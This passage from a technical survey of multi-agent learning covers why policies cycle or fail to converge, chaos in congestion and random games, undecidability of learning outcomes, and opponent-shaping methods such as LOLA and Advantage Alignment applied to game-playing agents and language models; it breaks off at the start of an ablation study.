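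A deployed agent also usually plays its latest policy, not the average of its policies over training. Suppose a player in Matching Pennies swings between playing Heads 10 and 90 percent of the time, and training stops at 90. An opponent who always plays Tails then wins an average of 0.8 per round, although the player's average policy was unbeatable. To deploy the average policy, developers would have to store old versions and draw one at random for each game, or train a new network to imitate the mixture, because averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their behaviour.

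In general-sum games, even averaging each agent's policy over time can fail, because separate averages lose the coordination between the players. Suppose two agents in Chicken alternate between the two outcomes in which one swerves and the other drives straight. They never crash, and each earns 2.5 on average. Each agent swerves half the time, but if both instead choose independently to swerve with probability one half, they crash in a quarter of rounds and each earn 2 on average.

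### Making the current policy converge

One remedy, called optimism, is to anticipate the next gradient by following twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the xy game with steps of 0.1, 100 optimistic steps shrink the distance from equilibrium to about 0.61 of its original value, whereas 100 plain gradient steps increase it to 1.64 times that value.

Regularisation adds a penalty that pulls each player towards a default policy. Subtracting 0.05x² from the first player's reward and 0.05y² from the second's puts −0.1 on the diagonal of the Jacobian, and 100 steps again shrink the distance to about 0.61. The temperature in Q-learning has a similar effect. The drawback is that the penalty generally moves the equilibrium, though not in the xy game, where the default policy is the equilibrium.

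Optimism does not move the equilibrium, but its guarantees are limited. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports that the optimistic version of multiplicative weights converges in two-player zero-sum games, but sometimes arbitrarily slowly, while the average of its strategies over T rounds converges at a rate of 1/T. For general-sum games, *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) lists only a guarantee of low regret for this method, and low regret concerns averages. Optimism counteracts rotation, but in Shapley's game nearby strategies also move away from the equilibrium, and with small steps optimism is too weak to prevent this.

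The current policy also converges more slowly when agents see only the payoffs of the actions they take, as most reinforcement learners do. *The Harder Path* (2026) explains that players have to play away from equilibrium to tell similar games apart, but have to stop doing so to converge. The paper proves, under one technical assumption, that no rule can guarantee that the current policy's expected error falls faster than T^(−1/3) in all zero-sum games, where T is the number of rounds. At that rate, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times at the usual rate of T^(−1/2).

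### Predicting sets instead of points

Even if learning never reaches an equilibrium, a theory could predict a set of outcomes in which the players will stay. One way to find such sets is to draw the game's preference graph, which has a dot for every combination of actions and an arrow from one dot to another wherever one player gains by changing its action alone. A sink equilibrium is a group of dots where the players can get from any dot to any other by following arrows, but can't leave the group.

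The Prisoner's Dilemma has one sink equilibrium, mutual defection, and the Stag Hunt has two, mutual Stag and mutual Hare. In Matching Pennies, the arrows form a cycle through all four combinations, so the sink equilibrium contains all of them. In Shapley's game, it contains the six combinations that the players cycle through and excludes the three in which both get nothing.

If players take turns at random to make improving changes, they are certain to end up in a sink equilibrium. *What preferences can* (2026) derives this from the standard theory of Markov chains. The replicator dynamics operate on probabilities, so their connection with sink equilibria is less obvious. According to *Preference graphs* (2025), every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains a sink equilibrium, and in zero-sum games the single sink equilibrium determines the single attractor. In other games, sink equilibria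 appear to be the guide to long-run behaviour, but the paper does not prove this.

*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposed the chain recurrent set as a prediction of where learning leads, which depends on the learning rule as well as the game. A joint policy is in this set if the players can return to it by following the rule with arbitrarily small nudges, like rounding errors in a computer. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every continuous deterministic system approaches its chain recurrent set. *α-Rank* uses a related idea to rank agents by how often they appear in the long run of an evolutionary process. In the Battle of the Sexes, this process spends half its time at each of the two coordinated outcomes.

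Predicting that learning ends in a chain recurrent set or a sink equilibrium is more reliable than predicting a Nash equilibrium, but often less informative. Under the replicator dynamics in Matching Pennies, every joint policy is chain recurrent, so the prediction rules out nothing. These predictions also don't solve equilibrium selection. The Stag Hunt has two sink equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and which one they reach still depends on the starting point.

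### When not settling pays more

Agents can earn more by cycling than by converging, although engineers usually treat cycling as a failure. In Shapley's game, the two players earn a combined 1 in each of the six cells they cycle through. At the equilibrium they average only 2/3, because a third of the time they land on cells where both earn nothing. Enough exploration would make them converge to this lower payoff. A local stability calculation shows that the equilibrium starts to attract Q-learners once their exploration temperature exceeds 1/6.

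Hussain and colleagues show that in games made up of two-player interactions, if the agents' total regret per round approaches zero and their average strategies converge to an equilibrium, their long-run average total payoff is at least what they would earn at that equilibrium. Across the 35 random games they tested, payoffs fell on average as exploration increased, but not in every game.

Czechowski and Piliouras prove a similar bound for rings of players with two actions each, if every player's better action depends on what its neighbour does and no two of its payoffs are equal. The average total payoff is then at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, five players each try to differ from their neighbour and earn 1 or 3 if they succeed, depending on which way they differ. Their total payoff is 3.75 at the equilibrium and 8 in the cycle that learning approaches.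 Both results concern the total, so an individual agent may still earn less by cycling than at the equilibrium.

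## Chaos: when small differences at the start defeat prediction

Chaotic learners never repeat their behavior exactly, and tiny differences at the start grow until any forecast fails, even if the forecaster knows the game and the learning rule perfectly. Agents that cycle also never settle, but someone who has watched one full loop can often forecast the next.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

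The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast small differences grow. If two runs start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after n updates is roughly

$$d_n \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda n}.$$

Suppose a single number x describes the state of learning, and each update changes x to f(x). An update multiplies a small gap between two runs by about |f′(x)|, and λ is the long-run average of the logarithm of this factor, ln|f′(x)|. Nearby runs converge if λ is negative and separate if it is positive. A positive λ is the usual sign of chaos.

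Suppose λ is 0.3, so gaps grow by about 35 percent per update. A forecaster who knows the starting point to one part in a million and can tolerate an error of 0.1 can predict about 38 updates ahead, or ln(100,000)/0.3. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only about 23 updates.

Small differences at the start can also matter when a game has several stable outcomes, but usually only near a basin boundary. In the Stag Hunt under the plain gradient, the boundary is the line p + q = 1.5. If a forecaster knows each agent's starting probability to within 0.01, only 2 percent of starts are too close to the line to predict, and halving the measurement error halves that share. For all other starts, the forecaster can correctly predict the final outcome, however long the agents take to reach it. In a chaotic system with λ = 0.3, by contrast, halving the error extends the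 forecast by only about two updates.

Chaos also differs from noise. If chaotic learners have no randomness, restarting them from exactly the same state repeats the same run, whereas noisy learners diverge even from identical starts. Most real training includes random choices, and chaos amplifies their effects as it does small differences at the start.

### Learning on two congested roads

Chaos can arise in a game with two actions and a single equilibrium. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study a large population of drivers who choose between two roads every day. The cost of each road is proportional to the traffic on it. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road and b the share at which both roads cost the same. The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, with costs in place of payoffs, so the next day's share is

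$$x \;\rightarrow\; \frac{x}{x+(1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}},$$

where a is proportional to the number of drivers and also rises with their learning rate. In other words, ln(x/(1 − x)) changes by −a(x − b) each day. If the first road is too crowded, drivers leave it, and if a is large, so many leave at once that the second road becomes too crowded.

Close to the equilibrium, each update multiplies the distance from it by 1 − ab(1 − b). The equilibrium is therefore stable until a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is about 9.5 for b = 0.3. Repeating the update for larger values of a gives these results:

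| a | Long-run share on the first road | λ | Average cost above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | settles at 30% | −3.0 | 0% |
| 12 | alternates between 54% and 6% | −0.28 | 27% |
| 15 | moves chaotically between 0.6% and 70% | about 0.3 | about 30% |
| 20 | repeats 87%, 0.007%, 3% | −0.2 | 78% |

At a = 15, one run starts with 20 percent of drivers on the first road and another starts with 20.1 percent. After three updates, both shares are about 66 percent. After 13 updates they are 51 and 42 percent, and after 23 they are 55 and 37 percent.

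Chotibut and colleagues prove that whenever b differs from 0.5, high enough demand produces Li-Yorke chaos. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close and separate again, infinitely often. If the roads are identical (b = 0.5), there is no chaos, but once a exceeds 8, the traffic alternates between two mirror-image splits. At very high demand, almost everyone takes the same road and switches to the other the next day, so the average trip takes nearly twice as long as it would with an even split.

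A system can be formally chaotic even when its typical runs are predictable. The map in the last row of the table has a cycle of three steps, which is enough for maps like this one to meet the Li–Yorke definition of chaos. But almost every starting point leads to that cycle, where λ is negative. The starting points that behave chaotically have a total length of zero.

### Averages that converge while costs rise

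In every row of the table, the long-run average share on the first road is exactly 30 percent. This follows from the update rule, since after n days ln(x/(1 − x)) has changed by −a times the sum of the daily deviations from b. Because this logarithm stays within fixed limits, the sum does too, and the average deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) proves the same for a broad family of learning rules.

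The average traffic matches the equilibrium even though the drivers have not found it. Their average cost exceeds the equilibrium cost by the variance of x divided by b(1 − b). This excess depends on how large the swings are, not on whether they are chaotic, and the predictable three-day cycle at a = 20 has the highest cost in the table.

### The same game under other learning rules

This chaos comes from taking steps that are too large. In continuous time, the same drivers would follow the replicator dynamics and always reach the equilibrium. For a fixed number of drivers, a small enough learning rate also brings *a* below the threshold. But *a* depends on demand as well as the learning rate, so if demand keeps growing, *a* can rise above the threshold again.

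Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare two update rules in a game that produces the same map. One rule multiplies each action's share by e^(δu), where u is the action's payoff and δ is the step size, and the other multiplies it by 1 + δu. When δ is small, the two factors are nearly equal and both rules approach the replicator dynamics. The exponential rule becomes chaotic when steps are large and payoffs are unequal, while the linear rule converges to the equilibrium for every step size.

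A game can also have both a stable equilibrium and chaos. This cannot happen on the two roads under multiplicative weights, because a stable equilibrium there attracts every start that puts some drivers on each road. Bielawski and colleagues used a different penalty in the "follow the regularised leader" rule, with b = 0.61 and a = 3.25. In their simulations, some starts led to the equilibrium and others to lasting chaotic swings, and they proved that the game has both a stable equilibrium and Li–Yorke chaos. The starting point therefore determines whether long-range prediction is possible in this game. Engineers who check only that learning returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance would miss the chaotic outcome.

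### From rock-paper-scissors to random games

Chaos can also arise without large steps. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found positive Lyapunov exponents in a version of rock-paper-scissors under the replicator dynamics, which run in continuous time. Such chaos is consistent with the theorem that players in these zero-sum games keep returning close to where they started, because they can return at irregular intervals and by different routes.

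A single example does not indicate how common chaos is. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, therefore drew games at random. Two players had 50 actions each, so each payoff table had 2,500 entries, which the researchers drew from a normal distribution and then kept fixed. The players learned by a version of experience-weighted attraction, a model that economists use to describe how people learn in games. Each player keeps a score Qᵢ for every action i and updates all of them after each step:

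$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + u_i, \qquad x_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}}.$$

Here uᵢ is the average payoff of action i against the opponent's current strategy, and xᵢ is the probability of choosing it. The memory-loss rate α sets how quickly the weight of old payoffs decays. With α = 0.01, a payoff from 100 steps ago has 37 percent of its original weight. The intensity of choice β sets how strongly the player favours actions with high scores.

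If play settles, each score approaches uᵢ/α, so the player chooses by softmax with a temperature of α/β. The resting points are therefore the quantal response equilibria described earlier. For small α and β, the ratio α/β alone determines whether the outcome is stable in a given game, so forgetting faster has the same effect as exploring more.

The second parameter, Γ, describes how the two players' payoffs are related. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and above 0 the players tend to benefit from the same outcomes.

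### Where learning settles, cycles or becomes chaotic

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to more players and mapped the typical results:

| Payoffs | High α/β (short memory or much exploration) | Low α/β (long memory and little exploration) |
|---|---|---|
| Positively correlated (Γ > 0) | one fixed point | many fixed points |
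| Negatively correlated (Γ < 0) | one fixed point | mostly chaos |

Cycles are common near the borders between these regions, especially where Γ is close to 0. The right-hand column shows the two main kinds of unpredictability. Agents whose interests largely agree settle, but where they settle depends on where they start, while agents whose interests conflict often do not settle at all.

In Galla and Farmer's chaotic games, a player's probability of choosing an action could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise until the player chose it often. They measured the Lyapunov exponents and used them to estimate the dimension of the motion, meaning the number of independent quantities it involves. An observer can forecast the next moves from similar moments in the past if the dimension is low, but when it is high, such moments almost never recur and the behaviour is hard to distinguish from noise.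 Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past data, though they tested only one learning rule.

Adding players makes a unique stable outcome rarer. Sanders and colleagues calculated the border of the stable region for games with very many actions. For unrelated payoffs and p players, learning has a unique stable outcome only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

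where e ≈ 2.718 and the payoffs are scaled so that an agent's actions differ in value by a standard deviation of 1 when everyone else chooses evenly. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.5 for 101. At a fixed ratio of 5, learning settles with ten players but not with eleven. In competitive games the threshold grows in the same way, so for any fixed ratio the stable region eventually disappears.

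Two-player zero-sum games are the exception, since any amount of memory loss stabilises them. With three or more players, even zero-sum games can be chaotic over a range of ratios.

The calculation shows where a unique outcome stops being stable, but not whether cycles or chaos replace it. Sanders and colleagues use simulations to find out. They report that their Lyapunov exponents indicate chaos in most of the unstable competitive region, but they do not present the values. The simulations are also small, because the payoff tables grow so quickly as players are added. With five players, they could give each only four actions, and the results matched the theory less closely than for two players with 50 actions each.

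Some runs also looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly converged to a fixed point. This happened most often when memory was long and payoffs were slightly positively correlated. An observer who stopped early would have classified these runs as chaotic.

### Outcomes that no algorithm can decide

Chaos limits prediction because nobody knows the starting point exactly. In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) found a limit that remains even when the starting point is known exactly. They constructed a game in which the replicator dynamics can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

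The construction translates a program and its input into a starting strategy, and a possible output into a region of the strategy space. Learning enters that region if and only if the program stops with that output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. So the question of whether learning ever reaches a given region in this game is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every start and region.

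The result has less effect on practice than it may seem to:

- It concerns an unlimited future. To find out whether learning reaches a region within a million steps, one can simulate a million steps.
- It does not make every game undecidable. The Stag Hunt calculations earlier give the outcome from any start that is not exactly on the boundary.
- The game is enormous. The proof guarantees one with at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions, although Andrade and colleagues expect that far fewer would suffice.
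- It applies to continuous time. For multiplicative weights, which take discrete steps, they could imitate only computations with a known time limit, because the gap between the two processes can grow with every step. Whether multiplicative weights can imitate every computer is an open question.

Andrade and colleagues also conclude that it is undecidable in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, since this is a special case of the undecidable question of whether learning reaches a given set. This conclusion needs further argument, because a special case of an undecidable question can be decidable, and the regions in the proof represent outputs of a program, not equilibria.

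The theorem rules out a universal method that takes any game, start and region and always answers correctly. A method that always works must restrict the games it covers or the period it predicts. Chaos is a separate problem, because it can make a forecast over 50 steps fail in a game with two actions.

### Why real systems may be more stable

The random-game studies assume that every entry in a player's payoff table is independent of the others, so even neighbouring actions have unrelated payoffs. Real payoffs usually have more structure. For example, a seller that raises its price by one cent earns almost the same as before. The normal distribution is a neutral choice when one knows only the averages, variances and correlations of the payoffs, but that does not make games drawn from it representative of those that agents actually play. The maps therefore show that chaos is common among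 unstructured games, but do not estimate how common it is in markets or on roads. Structure does not guarantee stability either, since the two-road game is a potential game with a single equilibrium and can still be unstable.

Forgetting and exploration are a stronger reason to expect stability, because designers can control both. In the random games, a high enough ratio α/β always produced a single stable outcome, but the required ratio rises with the number of players, and exploration can lower the agents' payoffs. Galla and Farmer also compared their settings with values other researchers fitted to people's choices in experiments. The comparison suggests that people may learn near or inside the chaotic region, although the experiments mostly used games with few actions.

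Forgetting helps only if the agents also learn in small steps. If the drivers on the two roads forget 10 percent of their accumulated experience each day and otherwise react as before, their equilibrium becomes unstable at a = 8.9 instead of 9.5. This happens because the drivers overreact to yesterday's traffic, and discounting older experience gives yesterday's traffic more influence. Exploring more does help them, because it weakens their reaction and so lowers a.

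### Who affects whom

In Sanders and colleagues' model, every player's action affects every other player, but in many systems an agent interacts directly with only a few others. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) studied Q-learners on a network, where each agent plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours. They found that stability depends on the number of neighbours per agent, not on the total number of agents.

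For unrelated payoffs, their condition gives a threshold temperature of √(e × number of neighbours), in the same units as before. Each agent in a ring has two neighbours, so the threshold is 2.3 regardless of the ring's size. If 50 agents all interact with one another, each has 49 neighbours and the threshold is 11.5.

Simulations with a finite number of actions showed the same pattern. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors with 50 agents, a temperature of about 0.3 was enough for a ring to settle, while a fully connected network needed much more exploration. In random games with 50 actions, adding agents to a ring did not change the temperature at which every game converged. Hussain and Belardinelli classified a run as non-convergent if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat after 75,000 steps, so this category can include slow convergence and complicated cycles as well as chaos.

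A sparse network gives less protection against chaos if all the agents share something, such as a road or a market, through which they affect one another. Drivers affect one another through congestion even if they never meet, and sellers do so through demand. An agent's neighbours then include every agent whose behaviour changes its rewards, which can be far more agents than it communicates with.

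### What a test in deep reinforcement learning would need

All these results concern equations, or agents that learn from payoff tables, usually with exact average payoffs. They do not measure how often agents with neural-network policies learn chaotically. Those agents learn from sampled experience, which adds noise, and their many parameters and changing learning rates make the theory hard to apply directly.

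To test for chaos directly, researchers could train two copies of the same group of agents from almost identical network weights, using the same random numbers, and measure how quickly the copies' behaviour diverges. They would need to compare behaviour and not just weights, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. They would also need to repeat the test with ever smaller initial differences. If the training dynamics were chaotic, each tenfold reduction would delay the divergence by a roughly constant number of updates. If the copies were instead close to a basin boundary, a small enough difference would usually lead both to the same final outcome.

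## Opponent shaping: learning that takes the other learners into account

Almost every learner described so far responds to what the other agents do now and ignores how its own behaviour affects what they learn next. An agent that cooperates unconditionally, for example, teaches its partner to defect. Opponent shaping is learning that takes this effect into account. Researchers use the word "opponent" even when the agents' interests partly agree.

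### Deriving LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method for multi-agent reinforcement learning, known as LOLA. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is an independent learner about to take one gradient step of size η:

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Agent 1 then tries to maximise its value after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), instead of its current value. For a small step, this is approximately

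$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because agent 2's gradient depends on what agent 1 does. Differentiating through that dependence gives the LOLA update:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha\Big[\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^\top \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is the ordinary policy gradient, and the second is the shaping term. It multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can influence that change. The influence is the cross-derivative of V₂, which measures how agent 2's gradient shifts when agent 1's policy does. (Foerster and colleagues drop one further term, which arises because ∇V₁ with respect to θ₂ also depends on θ₁.)

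In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, agent 1 gains 4p per unit of increase in its partner's probability q of hunting Stag, and the cross-derivative is 4. The plain gradient 4q − 3 therefore becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 4q - 3 + 16\eta p.$$

At p = q = 0.7, the plain gradient is −0.2 and the pair drifts to mutual Hare. With η = 0.05, the shaping term adds 0.56 and both agents move towards Stag. If both use LOLA, the basin boundary shifts from p + q = 1.5 to p + q = 1.25, which enlarges the Stag basin from 12.5 to 28.1 percent of the square.

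### Why shaping can lead to tit-for-tat

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA's shaping term pushes agent 1 further towards defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the term is −η(4 − p). The partner gains 2 by defecting rather than cooperating if agent 1 cooperates, but only 1 if agent 1 defects, so the partner's incentive to defect grows as agent 1 cooperates more.

The effect reverses if agent 1 can respond to past behaviour. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperated and with probability b after its partner defected, while the partner cooperates with a fixed probability q in every round. Each agent's objective is its average payoff per round, and a, b and q all start at one half. At these values, agent 1 gains 3.5 per unit increase in q. Raising a increases the partner's gradient by 3 per unit, because it increases the partner's reward for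 cooperating, and raising b lowers that gradient by 4 per unit.

| Probability | Ordinary gradient | Shaping term | Total for η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, cooperating after cooperation | −0.75 | 3.5 × 3 × η | +0.30 |
| b, cooperating after defection | −0.75 | 3.5 × (−4) × η | −2.15 |

The ordinary gradient lowers both probabilities, which is how independent learners end up defecting. The shaping term instead raises a and lowers b. This moves agent 1 towards tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action. Once a exceeds b by about 0.43, with agent 1 still cooperating half the time overall, the partner's gradient points towards cooperation. But if the look-ahead step η is below about 0.07, a falls too.

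Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. By the researchers' measure, the LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent for the independent learners. When the LOLA agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, their tit-for-tat rate fell to 66.4 percent.

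LOLA also stopped the cycling in repeated Matching Pennies. In the single-round game, the shaping term is −8η(2p − 1), which pulls p towards one half.

The researchers also paired different learning rules in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Second-order LOLA assumes that the other agent is itself using LOLA. Each cell gives the row agent's average reward first:

| | Independent learner | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
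|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent earns more with LOLA than with independent learning, whether the other agent learns independently or uses LOLA. An independent learner also earns more against a LOLA agent than against another independent learner, although it earns less than the LOLA agent does. If one of two LOLA agents switches to second-order LOLA, both earn less. Foerster and colleagues take these results as a sign that LOLA against LOLA may be stable among gradient-based rules, but they did not test LOLA against opponents that search for weaknesses by other means.

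### Shaping can move the agents off an equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, agent 1's ordinary gradient is zero, but its shaping term usually is not. Agent 1 would often benefit if agent 2 changed its policy, even though agent 2 has no reason to do so.

LOLA changes the outcome for the two firms from the earlier section on basins, which each produce 4 and earn 16 at the equilibrium. A firm that produces more gives its rival a reason to produce less, so the shaping term adds ηx₁ to firm 1's gradient, where x₁ is its output. With η = 0.1, if only firm 1 uses LOLA, it settles at an output of 4.29 and earns 16.5, while its rival cuts back to 3.86 and earns 14.9. If both use LOLA, each produces 4.14 and earns 15.4. The choice of learning rule is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each firm earns more by using LOLA whatever the other does, but both earn less when both use it than when neither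 does.

In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. Several fixes address this.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) starts from an older method called LookAhead, in which an agent predicts the other's next step but treats that step as fixed. LookAhead does not move equilibria, but without the shaping term its agents mostly defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *LOQA* (2024), the paper's method, SOS, interpolates between LOLA and LookAhead. This guarantees that agents starting close enough to a stable rest point of the original game converge to it.

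LOLA assumes that the other agent is an independent learner, so when two LOLA agents learn together, each predicts the other's step incorrectly. Assuming a LOLA opponent, then an opponent that assumes a LOLA opponent, and so on, gives a sequence that does not always converge. Willi and colleagues addressed the false assumption with COLA, which trains two neural networks, one for each agent's update, until each update is the correct shaping response to the other.

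Willi and colleagues proved that even mutually consistent updates can move agents off stable equilibria. Researchers had suspected that LOLA does this because of its false assumption. The example of the firms suggests another reason, since a firm that predicts its rival perfectly still gains by expanding if the rival will respond by cutting back. COLA converged over a wider range of look-ahead steps than LOLA. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents did not find tit-for-tat, although they earned close to the highest possible total.

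### The same policy, written differently

LOLA's outcome also depends on how the policy is parameterized. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gave LOLA agents the usual five cooperation probabilities for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but mixed the underlying parameters with an invertible formula, so the agents could still represent exactly the same policies. With the ordinary parameters, LOLA found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs after tuning, but with the mixed parameters it never did. When a neural network represented the policy, LOLA failed whenever the reward for cooperating was low.

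This happens because a gradient step measures distance in parameters, so the same policy can change in different ways depending on how it is represented. The dependence is especially awkward when an agent has to infer its partner's policy from observed actions, which don't reveal the partner's parameters.

Zhao and colleagues' POLA measures distance between policies instead. Each agent looks for the new policy that maximises its value after the other agent's update, minus a penalty for how much its own behaviour changes. In POLA's ideal form, identical policies always receive identical updates. The practical versions only approximate this and need many simulated games per update, but they were more reliable than LOLA. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where neural-network agents could condition on the whole history, POLA pairs nearly always cooperated with each other and mostly defected against an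 opponent that always defected, while LOLA pairs often learned to defect.

The results also held in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents that take every coin average zero. The POLA agents came close to the best cooperative score by mostly leaving each other's coins alone.

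### Learning to shape over many episodes

All these methods look only one or a few updates ahead, and they need to know or assume how the other agent learns. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) removes both limits by treating the other agent's learning as part of the environment. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes M-FOS as an inner agent that plays the game and an outer agent that chooses or adjusts the inner agent's policy between episodes. The outer agent maximises its total reward over the whole sequence of episodes, during which the other agent keeps learning. The outer agent can therefore give up reward early to influence what the other agent does later.

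A successor called SHAPER replaces the two levels with a single recurrent network, a neural network that carries a memory forward. The network takes the other agent's recent moves as inputs, which a strategy such as tit-for-tat requires. Its memory persists between episodes and can record how the other agent's behaviour is changing.

### Advantage Alignment

The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of policy parameters, which rules it out for large language models. Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues used to train the cooperative language models mentioned earlier, avoids the cross-derivative. It assumes that an agent's partner chooses actions by softmax over their estimated values, so the agent can influence its partner by changing what those actions are worth.

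The method relies on advantages. The advantage Aᵢₜ is how much better agent i can expect to do after the actions taken at step t than it could expect before them. Ordinary policy gradient makes agent 1's action more likely if A₁ₜ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ₜ with

$$A_{1t} + \beta\gamma\,A_{2t}\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_{1k}.$$

- The sum records how well things have recently gone for agent 1, with more weight on later steps. It is positive if the partner has mostly helped and negative if the partner has mostly harmed it.
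- A₂ₜ measures whether the current actions are good for the partner.
- β sets the strength of the shaping and corresponds to the inverse of the partner's assumed temperature. A partner that responds more sharply to values is easier to influence.
- γ is the discount factor.

If the sum and A₂ₜ are both positive, agent 1 learns to reward a partner that has treated it well. If the sum is negative, agent 1 learns to avoid helping its partner.

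Suppose agent 1 has just cooperated, with advantages of A₁ₜ = −1 for itself and A₂ₜ = 3 for its partner, and let γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. If the partner cooperated in the previous round and agent 1's advantage was 2, the sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The shaping term is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 2.43 and the total is +1.43, so cooperating becomes more likely in that situation. If the partner defected instead and agent 1's previous advantage was −2, the shaping term is −2.43 and the total is −3.43, so cooperating becomes less likely. Ordinary policy gradient would use −1 in both cases and discourage cooperation.

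With more than two agents, the shaping term adds up the advantages of all the others. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies this form to a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. With the default settings, even an extreme reward for green investment barely changed the outcome, so there was little dilemma to solve. The researchers therefore made the climate 70 times as responsive to spending. In this modified simulation, Advantage Alignment reached the highest total wealth of the methods they compared.

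### Language models trained to reciprocate

Without shaping, Piche and colleagues' language models drifted to greedy play. With Advantage Alignment, models from the Qwen family learned to reciprocate in all three of the games described earlier. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with one another and with a constant cooperator, and defected against a constant defector after losing the first round. The table gives average payoffs per round in the two splitting games, with the first-named agent's payoff first:

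| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with a greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with a cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Greedy agent with itself | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator with a greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The agents reached about 86 percent of the highest possible total in Split No-Comm when they played with copies of themselves. They lost little to greedy agents, whereas cooperators lost heavily. They also took advantage of cooperators that never retaliated, so they had not learned a general concern for their partner's payoff.

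The shaping term was necessary for these results but not always sufficient. With β set to zero, every run became greedy. In Split No-Comm, runs with shaping also became greedy if the agents trained only against their current selves and not against stored earlier versions too. The averages in the table include the two greedy seeds mentioned earlier. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

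Training also requires the other agents' advantages, and therefore their rewards. A company that trains both sides of a game in its own simulator has this information, but two companies whose agents meet in a market normally do not. Once trained, the agent needs only its own observations.

### How much shaping enlarges the cooperative basin

These experiments show that shaping can change the outcome, but they don't show which starting points it works from. Shcherbinin and colleagues measured this directly using the basin-entry probability, which is the chance that learners are inside the basin of a chosen set of equilibria after a fixed number of updates. The shaping method they use, Meta-MAPG, looks several updates ahead and adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning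 correction accounts for how that policy affects the other agents' later updates.

In the Stag Hunt, opponent shaping raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 27.0 to 42.6 percent. Most of the points that switched to cooperation were near the old boundary, where a small push is enough to change the outcome, and none switched from cooperation to defection. Stronger shaping raised the share to 62.8 percent. Ordinary policy gradient with steps of matching size stayed at 27.2 percent, so larger steps alone did not explain the gain.

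The researchers then removed each correction in turn, using 100 seeds per method:

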